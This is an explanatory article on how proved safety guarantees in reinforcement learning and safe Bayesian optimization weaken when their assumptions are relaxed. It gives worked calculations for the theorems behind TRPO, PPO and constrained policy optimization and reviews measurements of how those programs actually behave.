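# What survives of a safety guarantee after it is relaxed for practical use

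## What a safety guarantee states and how it is relaxed

Some AI methods come with a mathematical proof about how they will behave. The proof might show that a robot's controller never gets worse between training rounds, or that an automatic tuning procedure never tries a setting that would crash a drone. A *guarantee* here is a proved statement that, under listed assumptions, a bad outcome cannot occur or has at most a stated probability.

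The method in the proof is often too slow or too cautious to use, so its designers change it. For example, they may replace a worst case in the proof with an average, or take a larger step because it works better in trials. Such a change, called a *relaxation*, makes the method practical but takes it outside the conditions of its proof. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which proposes a way to train agents under strict safety limits, starts from an idealised update supported by theorems and then makes "a sequence of controlled approximations" to get a program that runs, as most methods in its field do. The program people use is then similar but not identical to the one in the theorem, and how useful the theorem is to them depends on which parts of it no longer hold.

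### The parts of a guarantee

A safety guarantee excludes a bad outcome over a range of situations. It rests on assumptions, and it usually prescribes constants. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem that has all of these parts. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error under numerical rewards, and the aim is to keep a measure of unsafe behaviour below a limit while a robot learns. The bad outcome is exceeding that limit by more than a small margin. The range is a fixed number of training rounds, starting from a controller that is already safe. The assumptions include a safety measure that changes smoothly as the controller changes, and known limits on the bias of the program's estimates. The numbers that the proof prescribes, its *derived constants*, are the largest permitted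 step and the number of practice episodes that each round needs.

The requirements derived in a proof can be very demanding. If the scale factors in the episode formula are set to 1, estimates must be accurate to 0.01, and each round is allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing that accuracy, a controller with 100,000 adjustable numbers needs about 40 billion episodes per round. Mestres and colleagues report that their experiments, on a humanoid robot and a small drone, met neither the episode requirement nor the step limit.

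A safety proof can guarantee no more than its assumptions support, as *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) points out for robots. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which argues for building AI systems around such proofs, puts the assumptions about the environment into an explicit *world model*. This is separate from the *specification*, which defines acceptable outcomes, and the *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification within that model. The paper also gives a simple rule for how errors in the world model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most 1 in 1,000 at each step, a property proved for 1,000 steps should hold in reality with probability at least 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent.

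"Safety" has a broad meaning in this literature. Dalrymple and colleagues use the word for whichever requirements on a system's behaviour are most important. Some guarantees exclude a fall in performance. Others keep a cost under a limit, rule out ever trying an unsafe input, or hold the probability of harm below a threshold.

A limit on the average number of unsafe steps can allow behaviour that a limit on the probability of any unsafe step rules out. Suppose a limit allows one unsafe step per episode on average. A robot that slips once in every episode meets it, and so does a robot that behaves perfectly in 99 episodes and spends 100 steps out of control in the next. Only the second robot would meet a 5 per cent limit on the probability of any unsafe step in an episode. Brunke and colleagues distinguish constraints that always hold, those that hold with a stated probability and those that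 training only encourages, and they place limits on an expected cost in the last and weakest group. Most research on safe reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft constraint, according to the survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

### The quantities in the proofs

A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an AI system chooses its actions or words. In each state, or situation the system can face, the policy assigns a probability to every possible action. A policy's *return*, J, is its expected total reward. Most definitions multiply each reward by a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so that later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds 0.37 to the return, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100.

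Training replaces an old policy with a slightly different new one, and many proofs limit the difference. Say the old policy turns left or right with equal probability and the new one turns left 60 per cent of the time. *Total variation* is half the sum of the changes in probability, (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1, and it never exceeds 1. The *KL divergence* averages the logarithm of the ratio between old and new probabilities, with the old probabilities as weights:

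$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} \approx 0.02$$

The KL divergence is 0 for identical policies, has no upper limit, and generally changes when the two policies are swapped. Total variation is never more than the square root of half the KL divergence, so limiting the KL divergence also limits total variation. A *trust region* is the set of new policies close enough to the old one for estimates made with the old one to be reliable. Its edge is usually set by a *divergence limit*, δ, the largest KL divergence the method permits.

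Many guarantees are *high-probability bounds*, which hold except with some small probability, the *failure allowance*. An allowance of 0.05 means that if someone repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh data, the bound would be false in at most about 5 repetitions out of 100. The allowance differs from the probability of harm. For example, a theorem with an allowance of 0.05 can bound a robot's collision rate below 1 per cent of its episodes. Allowances also add up over a run. In the theorem of Mestres and colleagues, an allowance of 0.001 per round leaves at least 90 per cent confidence after 100 rounds and no confidence after 1,000.

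A bound is *vacuous* if it is true but excludes nothing. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for a language model that writes answers of 4,096 tokens (pieces of words). With a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token, the classical theory limits the error in the predicted improvement to 1,677, but the reward never exceeds 1.

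Bounds on error rates have the same problem. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, note that for a network reading handwritten digits, 72 units in the first layer are enough to make the standard bounds vacuous. Their own method gave loose but nonvacuous error bounds of 16 to 22 per cent on a simplified version of the task, where the error on held-out test data was about 3 per cent.

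Theorists have since extended these guarantees to language models. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, guarantee accuracies within 6 to 11 per cent of the measured ones. Their bound subtracts a penalty that grows with the number of bits needed to write down what training changed. With 10,000 training questions, the penalty is about 0.19 for 1,000 bits and nearly 6 for a million, which leaves no guarantee at all because accuracy cannot exceed 1. So they compressed the trained change by a factor of almost 15,000 on average, and kept 84 to 97 per cent of the accuracy. The guarantee covers the compressed model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) objects that earlier bounds of this type need not hold for the original model. One of those bounds covers a version of Llama 2 with its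 weights cut to 2 bits each. Anyone who relies on such a bound to deploy the original model has relaxed the guarantee.

### Four ways to relax a guarantee

Proofs about training often limit the divergence between the old and new policy in every state, including states never seen. A program cannot check them all, so designers replace the maximum with an average over the states that the old policy visited. For example, a driving policy might encounter a child stepping into the road once in 1,000 steps. If training changes the policy by a divergence of 1 in that state and leaves it alone everywhere else, the maximum is 1 but the average is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.001. A divergence of 1 is large enough that a policy that braked half of the time in that state could now brake only 3.5 per cent of the time. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, set their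 limit on the average at 0.01, so this update would be well within it.

No better formula can fix this, because an average cannot limit a maximum. Li and colleagues prove this with a similar example, in which the average approaches 0 as the state becomes rarer while the maximum stays at 1. The average also weights states by how often the *old* policy visited them. If the new policy enters the dangerous state at every tenth step, the average over its own steps is 0.1, a hundred times the figure that the program checked. The average may still be sensible to monitor for ordinary performance, since a rare state usually contributes little to the return, but it is a poor choice when the harm happens in the rare state.

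Designers also replace derived constants with *tuned constants*, numbers chosen because they work well in trials. Safe Bayesian optimization, a family of methods for adjusting machines without trying unsafe settings, predicts how safe each setting is and subtracts some number of standard deviations to get a cautious lower limit. The theory has a formula for that number, the *confidence multiplier*, but some implementations use 2 instead. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) says this "invalidates all theoretical safety guarantees". A tuned constant need not be arbitrary. Engineers, for example, fit the partial safety factors in building codes, which scale up loads and scale down strengths, to calculated failure probabilities.

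Almost every working program uses estimates in place of exact quantities. Nobody knows the true expected cost of a robot's policy, so it has to be estimated by running the policy and averaging the cost over episodes. A plain average errs only by chance, and a proof can allow for that error by requiring more episodes. The estimators people prefer in practice vary less but are biased, and more episodes do not remove bias. Mestres and colleagues extend their theorem to biased estimates by widening the margin. But they have no tight figures for the biases in their own experiments, so even if every other assumption were met, nobody could say precisely how wide the margin is.

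Users also relax a guarantee when they assume its preconditions hold without checking them. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves that its method tries only safe settings, with high probability, provided that the measurement noise is well behaved and that the unknown safety function has a norm (roughly, a measure of how large and wiggly the function is) below some limit. Someone has to supply that limit, but *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) finds no way at present to derive it from what engineers typically know about a machine, and cites numerical experiments in which a wrong value led to significant safety violations. This relaxation is the hardest to spot because the program can implement the method in the theorem exactly.

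### What can remain

The useful questions about each relaxed method are which of these substitutions its designers made, what still holds afterwards, and what anyone has measured. What remains can be a weaker theorem, advice about which quantity to restrain, a condition someone can check during a run, or only a record of past success.

Mestres and colleagues relaxed a safety guarantee and proved a weaker one. They wanted to limit the probability that a robot ever leaves its safe states during an episode, but training tended to stall under that constraint, so they limited a discounted sum of costs instead. They proved that if the sum stays within its limit, the original probability limit still holds after multiplication by a factor that depends on the discount. For an episode of 500 steps, a limit of 1 per cent becomes 1.3 per cent with a discount factor of 0.999 and about 30 per cent with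 0.99. A user can therefore calculate how much weaker the guarantee is. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes a less precise relaxation. Its "Seldonian" algorithms keep the probability of undesirable behaviour at or below a chosen level but tend to need too much data. The "quasi-Seldonian" ones work with practical amounts of data but keep the probability only *approximately* at or below that level. The definition doesn't specify the size of the approximation error, which determines how much weaker the guarantee is.

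A theorem can guide the design of an algorithm even when its constants are impractical. The constant in Schulman and colleagues' proof would have made training very slow, but the proof identified the divergence between the old and new policies as the quantity to limit, and they built their algorithm around it. This kind of guidance doesn't rule out any outcome, so its usefulness has to be shown in experiments.

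A condition is more useful if it can be checked. Li and colleagues compute the divergence at every token of each sampled answer and discard the whole answer if any value exceeds δ. If the precondition held everywhere, no answers would be discarded. A low share of accepted answers therefore refutes the precondition, while a share near 1 supports it but doesn't prove it, because sampling can miss rare states. As the driving example shows, a check of 500 independently sampled steps has about a 60% chance of missing a state that occurs once in 1,000 steps.

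The remaining evidence is the system's track record. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, from which one may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. They add that this conclusion could stop holding if human drivers became more aggressive around such cars. Even without that change, the evidence is not very strong, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of driving its first million miles without a failure. Mestres and colleagues also report results for their robots. In simulation, their humanoid learned to walk with substantially fewer safety violations than under PPO, a standard training algorithm, and their real drone avoided its obstacles. Both robots did better than the bounds would have required, although the conditions for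 those bounds did not hold in the experiments.

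## Trust region policy optimization and PPO

One of the best-known relaxed guarantees in machine learning comes from Schulman and colleagues, who proved in 2015 that a particular way of training a policy never lowers its return from one round to the next. To make the procedure practical, they changed it in four places and named the result *trust region policy optimization* (TRPO). Two years later Schulman and another team at OpenAI simplified TRPO into *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which became a standard way to train simulated robots, game players and later language models. Neither algorithm meets the conditions of the 2015 theorem.

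### The theorem

Each training round collects experience with the old policy and uses it to choose a new one. Proving that return will not fall requires predicting how well the new policy will do before running it.

The proof relies on two quantities that describe the old policy. The *value* of a state is the average discounted reward that the old policy collects from that state onwards. The *advantage* of an action, A(s, a), is the change in that total if the policy takes action a in state s once and then carries on as before. An advantage of 2 means that the action is worth 2 more than the old policy's average choice in that state. The *performance difference identity*, which Schulman and colleagues take from a 2002 paper by Sham Kakade and John Langford, gives the new policy's return exactly:

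$$J(\pi_{new}) = J(\pi_{old}) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{new}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t A_{old}(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here γ is the discount factor, and the average is over the new policy's states and actions. The identity holds because an advantage is, on average, the reward at one step plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. Adding these up along an episode cancels every value except that of the starting state, leaving the new policy's total reward minus the old policy's.

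The trouble is that the identity needs the states that the new policy will visit, and the data come from the old one. The *surrogate*, L, therefore combines the new policy's actions with the old policy's states:

$$L(\pi_{new}) = J(\pi_{old}) + \sum_s \rho_{old}(s) \sum_a \pi_{new}(a|s)\, A_{old}(s,a)$$

where ρ counts the old policy's visits to each state, with later visits discounted.

The surrogate can be badly wrong. Suppose a delivery robot can take a road, which earns a reward of 1, or a bridge, which earns 2 if the robot crosses slowly and 0 if it crosses fast. The old policy takes the bridge on 10 per cent of trips and always crosses slowly, so its return, ignoring discounting, is 1.1. A new policy always takes the bridge and always crosses fast. Its return is 0, but the surrogate predicts 1.8. The surrogate includes the full gain from choosing the bridge but only a tenth of the loss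 from crossing fast, because the old policy took the bridge on only a tenth of its trips.

Smaller changes make the surrogate much more accurate. If the new policy takes the bridge on 20 per cent of trips and crosses fast on a tenth of those, the surrogate predicts 1.18 and the true return is 1.16. Both changes are about a tenth as large as before, and the error has fallen from 1.8 to 0.02 because it depends on their product.

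Theorem 1 of the TRPO paper turns this into a general bound. Let α be the largest total variation between the two policies in any state, and let ε be the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state. Then

$$J(\pi_{new}) \geq L(\pi_{new}) - \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

In one of the paper's two proofs, both policies run with the same random numbers, so that in any state they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α. Until their actions first differ, they pass through the same states and the surrogate has no error. The probability that their actions have differed before step t is at most 1 − (1 − α)^t, and after that happens the surrogate's error at each step is at most 4αε. The discounted sum of these errors over all steps gives the penalty in the theorem.

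The square of the total variation never exceeds the KL divergence, so the same bound holds with the KL divergence in place of α²:

$$J(\pi_{new}) \geq L(\pi_{new}) - C \max_s D_{KL}(\pi_{old}, \pi_{new})[s], \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The guaranteed procedure chooses the new policy that maximizes the right-hand side. If the new policy is the same as the old one, the divergence is 0 and the right-hand side equals the old return. Since keeping the old policy is always an option, the maximum is at least the old return. The new policy's true return is at least as large as this maximum, so the return never falls from one repetition of the procedure to the next.

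This argument requires exact advantages, a maximum over every state, and the full constant C. It also guarantees improvement only in average reward, so a new policy could count as an improvement under the theorem and still behave worse in some rare situation.

### How small the guaranteed steps are

TRPO's authors used a discount factor of 0.99 in their experiments, which gives

$$C = \frac{4 \times 0.99 \times \epsilon}{0.01^2} = 39{,}600\,\epsilon$$

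The constant grows quickly as the discount factor approaches 1, because an early difference between the two policies' actions can affect many later steps. It is 360ε for a discount factor of 0.9 and nearly 4 million ε for 0.999.

We can calculate how this affects the step size using a lemma in the same proof. A new policy's average advantage in any state is at most 2αε, so over a whole run with a discount factor of 0.99 the surrogate gain is at most 200αε. The penalty is at least 39,600α²ε. The bound can therefore guarantee an improvement only if α is below 200/39,600, or about 0.005. A policy that turned left half of the time could move to at most 50.5 per cent in one round. The largest permitted KL divergence is about 0.000026.

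The limit of 0.01 that Schulman and colleagues used is about 390 times as large. At a divergence of 0.01 the penalty is 396ε, and the surrogate's gain can offset at most 20ε of it, so the bound guarantees at best that the return falls by no more than 376ε. But the identity already implies that no policy can have a return more than 100ε below the old one, because each step loses at most ε. The bound is therefore vacuous at the setting they used, even for a program that has perfect estimates and enforces the limit in every state.

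Some of this looseness is easy to remove. Replacing α² with half the KL divergence in the proof would halve C, but the permitted divergence would still be about 200 times smaller than 0.01.

### From the theorem to TRPO

The TRPO paper states its departures from the theory and gives a reason for most of them. With the derived constant, the penalty "leads to prohibitively small steps", and the paper reports that it was hard to choose a smaller coefficient that worked reliably. TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the divergence and maximises the surrogate under that limit. Any penalty has a matching limit that leads to the same new policy, but the matching limit varies from round to round and nobody knows it in advance. The fixed limit of 0.01 is a tuned constant.

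Experiments in "Trust Region Policy Optimization" give some practical support for this change. The paper compares TRPO with the natural policy gradient, an older method that is nearly identical but uses a fixed penalty coefficient. With the best step size from a range of those tried, the older method did well on two easier tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swimming, but never got a simulated hopper or walker to move forward. TRPO solved all four tasks.

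The limit still applied to the maximum divergence over all states. "Trust Region Policy Optimization" calls this problem "impractical to solve due to the large number of constraints" and replaces the maximum with the average over visited states, the same substitution as in the example of the child in the road. A bound proved two years later, for constrained policy optimization, uses an average divergence from the start.

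To see how much the replacement mattered, Schulman and colleagues also ran a version that limited the maximum. This was feasible only on the cart-and-pole task, where the policy had just six adjustable numbers. Over five runs, it learned somewhat more slowly than the version that limited the average, and they concluded that the two limits have a similar effect. This is weak evidence about safety, because the task is one of the simplest in the field, with little room for rare but important states, and they compared only average reward.

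The theorem also assumes exact advantages, whereas TRPO estimates them by running the old policy. For each sampled action, it multiplies the action's estimated worth by the *probability ratio*, r, which is the new policy's probability of that action divided by the old policy's. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.5 and the new one would choose it with probability 0.6, r is 1.2. The robot experiments used between 50,000 and 1 million simulated steps per round. "Trust Region Policy Optimization" says that Kakade and Langford's treatment of estimation error would carry over to its setting, but omits it for simplicity.

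Finally, TRPO solves even this altered problem only approximately. It replaces the surrogate with a linear function and the average divergence with a quadratic one, both centred on the old policy. The quadratic function uses a matrix with one row and one column for each adjustable number in the policy. The walker's policy had 8,206 such numbers, so the matrix would have had about 67 million entries. TRPO uses conjugate gradients to find a good direction without building the matrix. It then tries the largest step that the quadratic approximation allows, and shrinks the step until the sampled surrogate improves and the sampled average divergence is within δ. Without this check, the program sometimes took steps that caused a "catastrophic degradation of performance".

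The check also matters for the guarantee because it enforces the average limit on actual samples, whatever the errors in the approximations. But it compares only surrogate values, so it does not show whether the true return has increased. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* claims only that, despite the approximations, TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement". Ivanov's (2019) review, *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, calls the program "only a resemblance" of the procedure with the guarantee.

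### Clipping in PPO

TRPO's updates are complicated and require a lot of computation. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) aims for similar reliability with ordinary gradient steps, which only require slopes. It reports that the obvious approach, returning to the theorem's penalty with a workable fixed coefficient, was "not sufficient", because no single value works well across different problems, or even throughout training on one problem.

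PPO instead limits how much the program can gain by changing the probability of any sampled action. For an action with advantage A and probability ratio r, the term in its objective is

$$\min\left(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\right)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. The range of 0.2 on either side of 1 is a tuned constant.

Suppose the old policy brakes with probability 0.5 in some state, and braking has an advantage of 2. Raising the probability to 0.55 makes the ratio 1.1 and the term 2.2, and raising it to 0.6 makes the ratio 1.2 and the term 2.4. At 0.7 the ratio is 1.4, but the clipped term is still 2.4, so going beyond 0.6 does not improve the objective for this sample. If the probability falls to 0.3 instead, the ratio is 0.6 and the minimum selects the unclipped term, 1.2. This term still increases with the probability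 of braking, so the gradient from this sample pushes that probability back up.

The term is flat beyond 0.6, so the sample stops raising the probability but does nothing to lower it. Each PPO round also makes several passes over the same data, which gives other samples many chances to move the ratio further.

The PPO paper compares these options on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, the best fixed penalty 0.72, and the best penalty that adapted during training 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the score was −0.39, mainly because training went very badly on one task. These results are clear evidence that some restraint is better than none. They are weaker evidence that a fixed penalty is inadequate, since the best one came within 0.02 of the best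 adaptive penalty. The fixed coefficients ranged from 0.3 to 10, so if the largest advantage is about 1, even the highest was nearly 4,000 times smaller than C.

The clipped objective, which Schulman and colleagues describe as a lower bound, is a lower bound on the surrogate, but the theorem needs one on the return. The return can be far below the surrogate, as with the robot on the bridge. Ivanov notes that the intuition of guaranteed improvement is lost in the form most programs use, which has no KL penalty.

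### Did the programs stay inside the trust region?

Between 2018 and 2020, several groups measured how TRPO and PPO behaved during training. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tracked PPO on six simulated robot tasks, with ten runs on each. The largest probability ratios exceeded 4 on all six tasks, although the intended maximum was 1.2. On three of the tasks, more than 30 per cent of the ratios were outside the clipping range.

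They also proved why this happens. Once a ratio is outside the range, its own sample no longer affects it, but a gradient step based on the other samples can push the ratio further out. Over a million samples, the condition for this held in 25 to 45 per cent of cases, depending on the task.

Even perfect control of the ratios wouldn't bound the KL divergence, because PPO computes the ratio only for the action that the old policy took. Suppose the old policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and takes the first. If the new probabilities are 0.5, 0.4999 and 0.0001, the ratio for that action is exactly 1, but the KL divergence is about 1.8, or 180 times TRPO's original limit. Wang and colleagues prove that the divergence can grow without bound in this way.

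Average divergence is better controlled. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) measured the divergence between successive policies on a simulated humanoid and other tasks. TRPO's average divergence stayed within its limit, as its design requires. It also nearly always stayed within the limit on data not used in the update, which is more informative because an update can satisfy the limit on its own samples and break it elsewhere. PPO's average divergence was also small, although its largest ratios were consistently out of range.

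But the limits themselves were now 4 to 13 times the original setting. Engstrom and colleagues tried many values of δ and kept the one that gave the best reward, ending up with 0.04, 0.07 and 0.13 on their three tasks. These values are roughly 1,500 to 5,000 times the largest divergence at which the theorem can guarantee any improvement.

The other condition, exact advantages, was far from met. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) compared the gradients that PPO and TRPO compute from about 2,000 steps, the usual number by then, with a near-exact gradient from 10 million steps on the humanoid task. The two were poorly correlated, sometimes with zero or negative correlation, and the correlation worsened on harder tasks and later in training. The network that estimates the value of each state was off by about 50 per cent on the walking task, but agents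 trained without such a baseline earned only slightly more than a tenth as much reward.

They also tested whether a step can raise the surrogate but lower the true return, which the theorem rules out. Early in training, steps that raised the surrogate also raised the true return, but later they often lowered it. Using several orders of magnitude more samples largely solved this problem for TRPO, because the direction of its updates then matched the true return much more closely. PPO's steps led to lower returns even with the extra samples. So much of the damage in TRPO seems to come from replacing exact advantages with estimates from small samples, while PPO has some further problem that better estimates don't fix. The agents nevertheless improved over training as a whole, which is enough to satisfy the "tends to" claim.

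### Where the gains came from

If these methods succeeded because of the trust region, changing how a program enforces it should change the results. Engstrom and colleagues noticed that the standard PPO program also contains nine additions that the PPO paper mentions briefly or not at all. For example, it rescales rewards and observations, and on some tasks it gradually lowers the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each gradient step. They removed these additions from PPO and added similar ones to TRPO. The table shows average rewards, each calculated from at least 80 trained agents.

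| Task | TRPO | TRPO with extras | PPO without extras | PPO | PPO without clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 | 2,867 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 | 2,371 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 | 831 |

Without the extras, PPO and TRPO were close on the first two tasks. On Hopper, the extras improved PPO by 17 per cent and TRPO by 21 per cent. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that most of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from the extras. The choice of method still made some difference, most clearly on Humanoid, where TRPO with extras beat PPO by 28 per cent.

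The last column shows results for a version of PPO with the clipping switched off and the extras chosen by search. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this version performs indistinguishably from full PPO. That claim is fair for Humanoid but too strong for Walker2d, where the version without clipping scored 13 per cent lower and the confidence intervals don't overlap. The survey also cites a 2021 study by Andrychowicz and colleagues, who trained 250,000 agents and traced most of the variation in results to three implementation details, none of them the clipping.

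Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that training failed on every task when they removed clipping or widened its range from 0.2 to 0.6. With the wider range, the largest KL divergence in a single state could reach 40.

The learning rate probably explains much of this disagreement. Engstrom and colleagues searched for a new learning rate after removing the clipping, and the best values were five to eight times smaller than those for standard PPO. Wang and colleagues list a single learning rate for their robot tasks, close to those Engstrom and colleagues used with clipping. On this reading, the experiments all suggest that large changes to the policy are dangerous, but that a program can work without clipping if something else keeps its steps small.

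### What remained of the theorem

The performance difference identity still holds exactly, and a small enough step that improves the surrogate still improves the return. But neither fact is enough to determine how small the step must be. C set that limit, and the programs people run take steps far larger than it would allow.

TRPO still limits the average divergence and checks that limit in every round, and the measurements on fresh data suggest that the limit holds. PPO drops this limit, but its users can still monitor the divergence themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, recommends doing so because a policy can change destructively even with clipping. A sudden jump in the average divergence would reveal many bad updates, though not all.

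The theorem's broader advice, to restrain each change to the policy, has held up well, but only in a rough form. Wang and colleagues found that performance generally rose as they strengthened the restraint, from no clipping to their own stricter methods. However, in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025), PPO with a single pass over each batch of data and a plain policy gradient method with no clipping both stayed within the ratio limit. Standard PPO, with ten passes, consistently broke the limit but scored higher than both. Good performance evidently doesn't come from staying inside the trust region, although moving far outside it can ruin a policy.

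Wang and colleagues also tried to restore the guarantee with Truly PPO, which adds a KL penalty whenever the policy leaves the trust region. They prove that the policy's return never falls under this method. Its average reward was about 25 per cent higher than PPO's on Walker2d and about 15 per cent higher on Hopper. But the proof requires the maximum divergence over all states and a penalty coefficient equal to C, or 39,600ε at a discount factor of 0.99, whereas the program they tested used the divergence at each sampled state and a coefficient of 5.

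## Constrained policy optimization

TRPO's theorem requires a limit on the maximum divergence, but the algorithm limits the average. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (Achiam, 2016) proved a similar theorem in which limiting the average is enough. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) applied that theorem to safety. Its algorithm, CPO, trains a policy to earn reward while keeping an expected cost under a limit. The paper also bounds how far a single update can exceed that limit.

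The cost is separate from the reward. For example, a robot might earn reward for speed and incur a cost of 1 for every step in an unsafe area. Its expected total cost, J_C, uses the same discounting as the return, and the designer chooses the limit, d, on J_C.

### A theorem about the average

Achiam's bound on the change in return is

$$J(\pi_{new}) - J(\pi_{old}) \geq \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[A_{old}(s,a)\right] - \frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D(s)\right]\right)$$

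where D(s) is the total variation between the two policies in state s. Both averages run over the states that the old policy visits, and the actions in the first one come from the new policy. The first average is the improvement that the surrogate predicts. The second allows for the surrogate's error.

The size of that error depends on how differently the two policies visit states, and the proof shows that this difference is at most proportional to the average of D(s). The policies can only start to visit different states after they act differently in a state they both reach. For example, the delivery robot can only reach the bridge more often by choosing differently at the fork. The old policy passed the fork on every trip, so the average includes the change in behavior there.

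How much harm the extra visits can do depends on ε, the largest *expected* advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. Suppose crossing the bridge fast had a cost of 2,000 instead of 2. The average divergence would be the same, but ε would be a thousand times larger. The theorem therefore still contains a maximum over all states, which no program can measure. Achiam acknowledges this difficulty and suggests using either a worst-case value for ε, which might make the steps too cautious, or a heuristic one, which might let performance fall.

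Because the new policy is not known in advance, the only safe choice for ε is its worst-case value, the largest advantage of any action in any state. The predicted improvement is then at most 2ε times the average total variation, while the penalty is 2εγ/(1 − γ) times the same average. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the penalty is 99 times the largest possible improvement. For any γ above one half, the penalty exceeds the largest possible improvement, so the guaranteed procedure never changes the policy.

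A smaller ε is justified if the new policy stays close to the old one in every state, but that condition limits the maximum divergence. It allows a total variation of about 0.005, the same as in TRPO's theorem. The theorem therefore remains true when an average replaces the maximum, but guaranteeing improvement still requires controlling some maximum.

### The worst fall and the worst excess cost

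Achiam and colleagues expected the fully guaranteed update to take steps that were too small, so CPO drops the penalty and limits the average KL divergence to δ. This gives up guaranteed improvement but still bounds the damage. If the old policy satisfies the cost limit, keeping it is always an option, so the chosen policy's predicted improvement is at least 0. The average total variation is at most the square root of δ/2. Substituting both into the bound gives

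$$J(\pi_{new}) - J(\pi_{old}) \geq -\frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}} = -\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The same argument with the signs reversed applies to the cost. CPO requires the surrogate's prediction of the cost to be within the limit, so the true cost can exceed the limit only by the surrogate's error:

$$J_C(\pi_{new}) \leq d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

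Here ε_C is the largest expected advantage measured in cost instead of reward.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound allows the return to fall by up to 1,400ε in one update. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the whole return cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.07. Even a small change in behaviour can break this limit. Suppose the old policy expects a further reward of 80 from some state. If the new policy raises the chance of crashing there and losing all of it by 0.1 percentage points, ε is already 0.08.

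Even for a smaller ε, the new bound adds nothing at this setting, because the performance difference identity gives a limit of 100ε, which is 14 times tighter and needs no trust region. The new bound is tighter only when δ is below about 0.00005, 200 times smaller than the usual setting. To guarantee a fall of at most 1 when ε is 1, δ would have to be about 5 billionths.

The safety bound is no better. Achiam and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.995, at which the bound lets the cost exceed its limit by about 5,600ε_C. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 200. With a cost limit of 10, as in two of their tasks, the bound therefore allows every possible cost once ε_C reaches 0.034. A robot whose chance of taking one unsafe step in some state rises by 10 percentage points has an ε_C of 0.1.

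### What the program computes

Each round of CPO runs the old policy for 50,000 or 100,000 steps. From these it estimates the current cost and how the reward and the cost respond to small changes in the policy's parameters. It then searches for the update that increases the reward most while keeping the predicted cost within the limit and a quadratic approximation of the average divergence within δ. If the current cost is 8 and the limit is 10, for example, the update may raise the predicted cost by up to 2. Finally, as in TRPO, CPO shrinks the update until it meets both conditions on the samples.

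The bounds assume that the program solves this problem exactly, with exact averages. The final check reduces the approximation errors, but it cannot detect the surrogate's own error, as in TRPO.

CPO also estimates the advantages, using neural networks. Achiam's 2016 paper extends the theorem to estimated advantages by increasing the penalty in each state by an amount proportional to the largest estimation error there. CPO does not make this adjustment, and the errors are unknown. In practice, one common setting of the estimator greatly overestimated the slope of the cost on the more complex robots and led to unsafe steps, so Achiam and colleagues chose another setting by trial.

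Sometimes the current policy exceeds the cost limit by so much that no step within the trust region would bring the predicted cost back under the limit. CPO then takes a *recovery step*, which ignores reward and reduces the cost as fast as possible. Neither bound covers this step, because both assume an update that meets the cost condition.

Recovery can also lead to a poor policy. *SB-TRPO* gives an example with a cost limit of zero. The agent can earn a reward only by entering a state where one action is safe and another is unsafe, so the best policy enters that state and takes the safe action. But entering raises the expected cost while the policy still sometimes takes the unsafe action, so CPO's updates never make entering more likely.

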